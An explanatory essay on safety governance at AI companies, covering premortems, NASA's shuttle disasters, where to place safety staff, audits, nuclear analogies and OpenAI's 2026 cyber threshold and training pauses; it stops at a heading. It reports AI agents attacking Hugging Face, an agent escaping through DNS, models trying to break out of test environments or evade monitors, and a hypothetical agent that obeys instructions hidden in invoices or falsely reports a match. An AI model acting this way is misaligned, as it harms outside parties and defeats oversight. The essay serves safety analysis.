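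Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and recommended more effective changes. The scenario came from a real project that had run into serious trouble, and the premortem teams were also better at identifying the risks its planners had missed. This check against real events makes the result more persuasive than a panel's opinion alone, although 101 people in teams of this size make only about 17 to 25 teams. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem did better in three of its hypothesis tests.

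Unlike the torpedo plans, which nobody carried out, the plans in a field test at Michigan Tech were put into action. *Premortem light* (2016) reports that 48 officer cadets attempted six unfamiliar outdoor challenges in small teams. They used a short premortem for three of the challenges and their usual way of checking a plan for the other three. With the premortem, the teams planned better, made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and the course took no longer overall. Later results from 52 cadets were similar. These were short tasks with quick feedback, so the benefit might be smaller in a year-long software project.

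A team can also identify a problem without changing its plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, with too many levels or branching paths, but few teams scaled back their designs, perhaps because adding a fix is easier than giving up a feature the team wants to build.

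Gandhi and colleagues found a similar gap. Participants who had done a premortem were no more likely to use an opportunity to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction. They were also more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. That may be accurate for a basketball prediction, but the habit would be more worrying in a company, because a team that blames a rival or a change in the law has no reason to examine its own product. However, these participants were making personal predictions, without colleagues to challenge a convenient excuse.

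In a passage quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), Kahneman guessed that a premortem held just before a company adopts a plan would lead to useful changes but not to the plan's abandonment. He still recommended premortems because they take so little effort. The air-campaign software is an example of the benefit, since a short exercise led the team to use a solution that its own developers already had.

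Much of the favourable evidence comes from Klein, who invented the method, and from Elizabeth Veinott, who worked with him and later led research on it at Michigan Tech. Gallop and Bischoff's study is therefore especially useful. A replication by another group would be more valuable than another experiment on students' confidence.

### Better forecasts

None of these experiments shows that premortems improve calibration. Confidence ratings for a lockdown plan can't be checked for calibration, because nobody tried the plan and counted how often it worked. Gandhi and colleagues chose tasks with real outcomes but reported changes in confidence, not whether predictions became more accurate. In 2015 Koellinger and Treffers could find no empirical evidence that the method reduces overconfidence, though they thought it might.

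Research on the planning fallacy suggests that people can imagine trouble without changing a forecast. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reports that participants described pessimistic accounts of how a task might go, then largely disregarded them when predicting when they would finish. Buehler and colleagues later asked people to consider obstacles and then describe in detail how a task could take much longer than expected. This led people to predict later completion dates and removed most of the bias. A detailed story may therefore affect a forecast more than a list of obstacles does, but the evidence concerns completion dates, not the risks of a product.

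A premortem also gives no outside view, so it is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating a probability. A company could test whether premortems improve its forecasts by running them for a randomly chosen half of its smaller launches. It would record probabilities for the same problems in every launch, then check whether the forecasts were more accurate for the launches that had a premortem.

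### Premortems at AI companies

There is little public information about whether AI companies hold premortems before releasing models. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommended them for AI projects and compared them to the war games that US defence and intelligence agencies use, but this doesn't show whether companies hold them. The list of possible harms in OpenAI's Safeguards Report has a similar purpose, but it starts from what could happen instead of assuming that the release has failed.

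In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off services such as banking or power. According to *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026), OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. Like premortems, these exercises begin by imagining a disaster, but Axios mainly described preparations for the public and political reaction, not decisions about whether a particular model was ready.

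### A worked premortem for an AI agent

Suppose a company plans to launch an agent that pays bills for small businesses. It reads emailed invoices, matches them to orders and sends the money once the customer approves. The leader asks the team to imagine that six months have passed and the company has had to withdraw the agent. Three people each write a story explaining why.

| What went wrong | Early sign | Test or launch condition |
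|---|---|---|
| A criminal hid instructions in an invoice. The agent changed a supplier's bank details, and the customer's payments went to the criminal. | The agent edits payment details after reading a document, although nobody asked it to. | Red teamers send 300 invoices with hidden instructions, and the agent must obey none of them. A person must confirm every change of bank details. |
| The agent couldn't open an order, so it guessed the amount and reported that the invoice matched. | The agent's reports differ from the logs of what it did. | Staff remove a necessary file from 300 test tasks. The agent must stop and report the problem every time. |
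| Customers checked payments carefully for two weeks, then approved everything. Nobody noticed for a month that the agent was paying some bills twice. | Customers spend only a few seconds on each approval. | The software blocks duplicate payments. The company starts with 100 customers who agree to receive harmless planted errors, and expands only if they catch at least 90%. |

The first two tests would probably catch a common fault. If the agent obeyed hidden instructions 1% of the time, the chance that it would pass all 300 attempts is

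0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

If it obeyed them 0.1% of the time, it would still pass the test about 74% of the time. So the test is not enough by itself, and the rule about bank details limits the damage from a fault the red teamers miss. The third problem depends on how customers behave after weeks of use, so the company can't rule it out in a laboratory and has to start with a small launch.

Someone might also write that customers left because a rival released a free AI agent. That could happen, but it gives the engineers nothing to test. To counter the tendency to blame outside events, the leader could ask each person for at least one story in which the team's own decision caused the failure.

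The team still has to decide which stories justify a delay. If blocking duplicate payments takes a day, the team can do it without agreeing on how likely the fault is. Testing with planted errors might take a month, so the team would need to estimate how often customers stop checking and how much money they could lose. The builders might then suggest something that wasn't in the plan, such as holding every payment for 24 hours so customers can cancel it.

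## Should safety staff sit apart from product teams or work among them?

A team that finds a serious fault during a premortem may still launch if the people who noticed it have no power over the decision. How much power safety staff have depends partly on where they sit in a company and whom they report to. Some of the best evidence comes from NASA, because investigators of its two space shuttle disasters established who knew about the danger, whom they told and who overruled them.

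### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how often they expected to lose a shuttle. Working engineers said about once in 100 flights, and managers said about once in 100,000.

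Feynman wrote that, at the failure rate NASA's managers estimated, the agency could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. A safety officer had already taken the outside view by counting 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a mature rocket built with special care might have a failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably couldn't reach 1 in 1,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

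Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to reassure the government, which paid for the shuttle, or may have believed it because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. Putting engineers and managers in the same office might fix the poor communication, but not the managers' desire to reassure the government.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA's booster managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to approve the launch, and the engineers had no vote. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice to accommodate a major customer.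 The NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know that the engineers had objected.

The engineers had good evidence but presented it badly. They concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, some of which had launched in warm weather, so the link with temperature looked weak. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

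(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%.

The commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. Still, anyone with the flight records could have found the pattern in an hour. The commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. NASA had safety staff, but they worked for the people whose work they were checking. At the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development.

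### How damage came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's decision to launch Challenger followed years of smaller ones. NASA had designed the booster joints assuming that hot gas wouldn't damage the O-rings. After engineers found damage on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they studied it, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin, and accepted the risk. The next damaged seal looked like something they had already explained. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, most people followed NASA's rules and each step seemed reasonable at the time, so a check on whether staff followed procedure would have found little wrong.

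The engineers closest to the boosters had helped make the damage seem acceptable before some of them tried to stop the Challenger launch, so knowing a product well doesn't guarantee caution. The earlier safe flights were also weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each flight would survive 24 launches about 38% of the time.

NASA repeated the pattern with Columbia. Insulating foam had often broken off the shuttle's fuel tank without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see this as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece hit Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. Columbia broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. The investigation board found that engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA's usual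 standard was to prove it was safe.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and approve every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would need permission from someone whose budget didn't depend on the launch date.

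One of the board's models was the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which divides authority in a similar way. The manager in charge of a submarine can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has approved, and other staff check that the work was done. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since it began SUBSAFE in 1963, it has lost one, the *Scorpion*, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from the *Scorpion*'s overhaul to return it to service sooner. Better technology probably explains some of the drop in losses.

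### The two designs

Safety staff in a separate unit have their own managers, budget and career path. Those embedded in a product team usually share its deadlines and rewards. Either design can fail, because safety staff have to find a fault, report it and get someone to act. The invented figures below show how the chances of success at each step multiply.

| Arrangement | Find the fault | Report it | Managers act | Overall |
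|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 90% | 50% | 90% | 41% |
| Separate, can only advise | 60% | 95% | 60% | 34% |
| Separate, can stop the launch | 60% | 95% | 100% | 57% |
| Separate, can stop the launch, but lacks information | 40% | 95% | 100% | 38% |

On these figures, a separate unit that can only advise does worse than embedded staff, even though it is more honest. Giving the unit the power to stop a launch improves its results, but a product team can undo most of that gain by withholding information. A tester who works in the product team but answers to a separate unit might find 90% of faults and report 80% of those. If that unit can stop a launch, the overall figure is 72%. A unit with that power will also stop some safe launches, which the table doesn't count.

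Silicon Valley Bank had a separate risk department that failed to protect it. Kroll and colleagues describe how the department's stress test showed that rising interest rates would threaten the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing assumptions in its risk model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. The staff knew about the threat, and managing risk was their job, but the bank's culture discouraged bad news that might slow its growth.

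Research on organisations that must explore new ideas while delivering existing products gives some guidance, although little of it concerns safety. James March argued in 1991 that companies tend to neglect exploration because improving what they already do brings quicker and more certain rewards. Work to prevent a rare disaster also has slower and less certain rewards. In March's computer model, members learned an organisation's official beliefs while the organisation learned from members whose beliefs were more accurate. When newcomers adopted the official beliefs quickly, the organisation ended up knowing less, because fewer people could still correct it. Safety staff who join a product team could likewise adopt its beliefs and become less able to correct them. Replacing these staff regularly would bring in fresh opinions, but each newcomer would know less about the product.

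In 2004 Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman reported on 35 attempts by established businesses to launch a breakthrough product or service. More than 90% succeeded when the new venture was a separate unit whose manager belonged to the same senior team as the managers of the existing business. About a quarter of those run inside the existing structure succeeded. None succeeded when the company used a cross-functional team or a unit with no support from senior managers. The sample is small, and launching a product is different from preventing a bad launch. But like the evidence from NASA, the failure of the unsupported units suggests that separation is of little use without a connection to the people in charge.

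Cristina Gibson and Julian Birkinshaw made the case for letting individuals do both jobs. They surveyed 4,195 people in 41 business units, also in 2004. Units that combined demanding goals with support and trust were better at delivering current work while adapting to change, and their managers rated their performance higher. That supports asking engineers to take responsibility for safety. However, these ratings are weak evidence of how well a unit prevents rare disasters. A unit could earn high ratings for years while a danger grew, and NASA launched 24 shuttles successfully before it lost Challenger.

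### Who decides at the leading companies

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the safety advisers and their chair. The advisers serve one-year terms, and the company's leaders can reappoint them. The leaders can also make a decision without the advisers, so the advisers can't hold up a launch by delaying their advice. This prevents deadlock, but advisers who often recommend delay must rely on the leaders they frustrate to reappoint them if they want another term.

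The board's Safety and Security Committee is more independent than it used to be. Altman was one of the four directors leading the committee when OpenAI (2024) announced it, so he would have been reviewing his own decisions. He left the committee later that year, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now leads it. According to OpenAI, the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI (2025) says the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

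The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) goes further, reporting that the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, and that Paul Christiano was joining it. Christiano thinks the AI industry isn't on course to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. The 2025 framework gives the decision to the chief executive and lets the board reverse it. The difference matters most when the committee does nothing, because a model it hasn't reviewed is released unless its approval is required.

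OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisers' recommendation, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. These options help someone who thinks colleagues skipped a test, but don't clearly help someone who, like some of Thiokol's engineers, thinks colleagues ran every test and reached the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI proposed a stronger arrangement for training in September 2026, when it published guidelines for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone other than the case's author must look for flaws in it, assess the risk independently and write a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. The leader responsible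 for the run is also accountable for its safety in performance reviews, so a builder has some of the same incentives as a safety officer.

Suppose three leaders review each case, and each would veto 60% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones. If they judge independently, at least one will veto

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

of the dangerous runs, but also 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the safe ones. If they all rely on the same misleading test, three vetoes are worth little more than one. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and they give these leaders a veto over training, not over the release of a finished model.

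In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gave its Responsible Scaling Officer a share in decisions about risk. It also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if a report concerned the officer. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on having an executive in charge of risk, Anthropic got 75%, three others got 25%, and the median was zero.

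The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allow general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. The February version gave examples of such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council, but didn't explain how they vote.

| Decision | Who advises | Who decides | Who can review or reverse it |
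|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, release | Safety advisers | Chief executive or delegate | Board |
| OpenAI, training (2026 guidelines) | Author of the dissent report | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Oversight bodies can inspect the safety case |
| Anthropic, risk assessment | Internal reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust see the feedback, and the Trust can request outside review |
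| Google DeepMind, release | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | No appeal described |

None of these arrangements is as independent as the authority the Columbia board recommended. The executives who decide work for a company that earns money from releases and funds its safety staff. Anthropic comes closest by naming a risk officer and giving the Trust, a body outside management, the power to call in reviewers. But the Trust can rely on that power only if it hears about a problem before the release.

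### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI (2023) created a dedicated Preparedness team alongside the safety advisers in its first Preparedness Framework. The team assessed whether models could contribute to a catastrophe and designed ways to contain the danger. As recently as May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework listed the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems separately among the people who could propose changes to the framework.

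In July OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him in the interim. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

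The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since OpenAI hired him from Anthropic in February, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relied on that report and noted that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI had previously dissolved its Superalignment team and a team working on AGI readiness. Jan Leike repeated his earlier criticism of the company to the Financial Times.

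On 18 August OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

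OpenAI didn't dispute that it had assigned the risks to different senior staff, so the two accounts differ mainly over whether those people still form a team. Outsiders could settle much of that question if OpenAI said who belongs to the team, who leads it below Jain, whether it has its own budget, and who writes the combined assessment of a model.

There is a good argument for spreading safety staff across product teams. The Next Web points out that a central unit can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that specialists who sit with engineers understand the systems better and can fix faults sooner. OpenAI called its reorganisation streamlining, while it was preparing to go public and Altman was telling staff to drop "side quests". A company can reorganise both to save effort and to improve safety.

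The main danger is that nobody adds up the risks. Suppose OpenAI would refuse a release with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. Three specialists each find a 0.4% chance in their own area and approve the release. If the dangers are separate, the total is about 1.2%, which exceeds the limit even though no specialist made a mistake. Risks can also make one another worse. OpenAI's framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods could get around the company's monitoring, and so weaken its control of every other risk. Jain and the safety advisers could still assess the risks together, but they need the time and information to do it.

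OpenAI slowed one Astra model in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September. This is evidence against the most alarming interpretation, because it shows that someone in the new structure could still stop a launch. The Next Web had proposed a test of whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or someone else would discover it. The September result was mixed, because a newspaper broke the news but OpenAI's head of safety explained the decision to the paper.

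Two good decisions don't show that the reorganisation helped. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra appeared in test scores, and a fault that spans two specialists' areas would be a harder test of the new structure. The arrangement may also change again. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework itself.

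### An auditor who reports to the board

A board can't supervise safety well if everything it knows comes from the executives it supervises. Banks and publicly traded companies usually deal with this through internal audit, a group of staff who check how the organisation manages risk and report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI companies could do the same. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors.

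A safety adviser judges whether a model is safe enough to release, while an auditor checks whether the company's process for making that judgment works. For example, an auditor might choose ten past launches and check whether the advisers received all the results, whether anyone changed a test after the model failed it, and whether managers fixed problems as promised. If NASA's auditors had tracked whether contractors' objections reached the officials who approved launches, they might have found that bad news often did not.

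Gomez and colleagues describe three levels that auditors can examine: the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), and the people and committees that make decisions. Checks on a model give the most direct evidence about its dangers, but they need scarce experts and go out of date quickly as people find new jailbreaks. Checks on decision-making are cheaper and last longer, but auditors can end up approving an orderly process that doesn't work. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written policies in 2017, yet failed to patch a known weakness, which hackers then exploited. A board therefore needs evidence from more than one level.

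Choosing an auditor involves a similar trade-off to choosing between separate and embedded safety staff. Employees know the company and can see secret material without taking it outside, but outsiders may suspect them of protecting their colleagues, and an engineer who becomes an auditor might have to assess controls they built. An outside firm looks more independent, though it knows less about the technology and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor on the staff who can bring in outside specialists and limit what each one sees.

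A bigger problem is that audits are slow compared with model releases. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss about three releases. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about as long as the 50 days between OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and its release of GPT-6.2 Astra. More frequent audits would also take time from the safety staff who must answer auditors' questions. Audits are therefore better suited to finding weaknesses that persist across releases than to catching a fault before launch.

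Internal auditing also helps only if the board wants to hear what the auditors find. Auditors who report to a committee that includes the chief executive aren't fully independent of management, and a board can still ignore a critical report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking how well they manage serious risks, and to report the results to the board or a similar body, but it doesn't require them to have an internal audit team.

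### Can AI companies work like nuclear plants?

David Robinson, the OpenAI employee who resigned in October 2026, wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that he means layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Robinson wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do".

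Backup systems can help an AI company for the same reason that they help a power plant. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail only one time in a thousand. But in 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima flooded several backup generators at once. Suppose that a shared cause defeats all three safeguards 2% of the time. The chance that they all fail is then

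0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%,

about 21 times higher than if they had been independent. In AI, a model that can tell when it is being watched might pass its safety tests and also evade the monitors that are supposed to catch what the tests missed. Adding a fourth monitor of the same kind would not help much. A limit on what the model can physically reach might help more, because it doesn't depend on reading the model's intentions.

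AI companies can also apply the nuclear industry's practice of giving operators the authority to stop. Nuclear operators can shut down a reactor without asking the sales department, and automatic systems will do it if they don't. When one of OpenAI's training runs went wrong, staff needed two and a half hours to stop it by hand. Under the company's new guidelines, training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Pausing training is in one respect easier than stopping a reactor, which keeps producing heat after it shuts down, but it doesn't undo an attack that an agent has already carried out on someone else's computers.

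The comparison is weaker on measuring risk. Nuclear engineers can list many of the ways a plant might fail, such as a broken pipe or a stuck valve, and estimate how often each happens from the records of similar parts. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. To be 95% confident that a system has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure each year, a company would need about 3,000 years of operation without one. A model may be on sale for only a few months before its successor replaces it, and the successor may fail in ways that no earlier model could. Running thousands of copies doesn't solve the problem, because they share the same faults.

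OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The difficulty is real, but it doesn't excuse a company from practices that need no failure statistics, such as recording near misses and giving staff the right to stop work. It is also a reason to build new models more slowly, since a company that can't estimate a risk from experience needs more time to study it.

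Nuclear plants have also suffered from the pressures that Robinson describes. The Soviet government wanted reactors quickly and played down their flaws. Before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, operators postponed a safety test for hours so the plant could keep supplying electricity to factories trying to meet their quotas. The late shift then ran the test without recognising how dangerous the reactor's condition had become. A company that copied the nuclear industry's equipment and paperwork without changing how it treats deadlines could repeat that mistake.

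The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines the two designs by stationing its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They walk around the plant, attend meetings and get to know the equipment, but they work for the regulator, which limits how long they can stay at one site so that they don't become too close to the staff. OpenAI's plan to let four outside organisations assess its models from inside the company would similarly let the assessors learn how the work is really done. But OpenAI invited them and can presumably end the arrangement, which a power company can't do with a federal inspector.

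## Do rules written in advance hold when a launch is near?

AI companies mostly follow safety rules that they wrote themselves. They write the rules early because staff may judge the danger differently when a launch is near. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. With a safety framework, a company similarly decides in advance what would make it stop. If mindset theory is right, people are more open to bad news while they are still weighing a plan than once they are carrying it out.

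A firm rule has a cost too, since managers who want to override it may have learned something new. In the earlier worked example, waiting cost 10 units and the possible harm cost 1,000. Suppose a rule tells the company to wait, and managers object that the danger is smaller than the rule assumes. If they are right and the risk is 0.2%, releasing the model saves 10 − 2 = 8 units. If they are wrong and the risk is 2%, releasing it loses 20 − 10 = 10 units. Overriding the rule pays on average only if the managers are right more than

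10 / (10 + 8) ≈ 56%

of the time. A company that expects its managers to do worse than that under pressure should bind them in advance.

Rules written in advance need enforcers who don't feel the pressure to launch, and a company that writes, interprets and amends its own framework has nobody in that position.

### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI wrote its current threshold for "Critical" cyberattack capability in April 2025, when none of its models met it. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model at the lower "High" level. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must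 "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI's tests of Astra in the summer of 2026 show how such a rule works in practice. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so staff built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

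The safeguards had to address both criminal use of Astra and Astra acting against instructions. In cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made 20 attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the risk from repeated attempts meant OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and added monitors that could stop a task.

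Staff tested whether Astra would exceed its instructions by setting traps with the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never tried to.

OpenAI decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework gives no probability for "sufficiently", and the evidence was weaker than it looked. Four weeks after OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. Under the rule, OpenAI had to collect evidence and publish a reason for release, but that reason could still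 be wrong.

### What OpenAI stopped, and why

Before OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, it had stopped other training because of the Hugging Face attack. Much of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had learned or done | What stopped or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks |
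| 7 August | It couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical | Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules stopped |
| 18 August | It was still strengthening its safeguards | Smaller runs continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| 28 August | It had put new safety and security requirements in place | The large run restarted, while some small experiments stayed on hold |
| 25 September | Another agent had escaped | Training of the most advanced models stopped again |
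| 23 October | It had tightened security further | OpenAI announced that training had resumed, without internet access |

On 7 August OpenAI stopped only part of its work on Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent. Training and tests that met the new requirements could continue. Eleven days later a significant number of tasks were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first.

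It is debatable whether this satisfied the rule to halt development. The framework lets work continue once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the company could argue that its new requirements met that condition. But it wrote them for a model that already existed, and no outsider had to agree that they were adequate. In 2025 OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising an update.

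The attack on Hugging Face probably did more to stop training than the threshold did. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the two-week pause began in late July, before OpenAI had the test results that raised concern about Astra. Astra took no part in the attack. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, so the rule about halting Critical models didn't cover it.

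OpenAI had also put its strongest protections on its products instead of its research. It later concluded that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the attack, but it hadn't monitored all of the training and testing in which models used tools. Fortune (2026) reports that the company learned of the attack a week after it happened.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate case in which staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. They suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. No threshold required this response, so it depended on people's judgement.

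TechSpot wondered whether Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action had influenced the slowdown. Sanders published his letter to the companies on 10 August, after OpenAI had paused training and restricted work on Astra, so it doesn't explain either decision. It may have influenced what OpenAI did or announced afterwards.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent sent queries to a public chatbot, even though it was supposed to have no internet access. It sent them through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. The harm was small compared with the summer's attack, but OpenAI's new controls still had a gap.

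The escape also tested a rule that OpenAI had published a month earlier. Staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later. David Robinson, describing what seems to be the same incident, says staff stopped the run two and a half hours after the alarm. Either the alert had the highest priority and staff missed the deadline by almost two hours, or the monitoring system gave an escape too low a priority.

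OpenAI abandoned that training run and paused others. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for more. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, four weeks after disclosing the pause. Stating the conditions at the start made it harder for the company to switch to easier ones when researchers became impatient, though it still judged for itself whether it had met them.

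### An exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

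The case for the exception is that safeguards prevent less harm when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Announcing the conditions in advance is also more honest than promising never to adjust and then adjusting quietly. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that experts disagreed about the new framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories. The AI critic Gary Marcus said the clause about rivals showed that competition rather than safety governed OpenAI's decisions.

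The main weakness is that a careless rival could lower the minimum safeguards OpenAI must keep. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attacks and a rival's block 50%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, but OpenAI assesses the risk itself. Several companies could also each add a little risk and correctly call their own contribution small, even as the total grows.

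When OpenAI announced that it would release Astra, it justified the decision by citing the model's own safeguards and didn't mention what rivals had done. The decision therefore doesn't support the fear that OpenAI would use the exception as soon as it had a Critical model to sell.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

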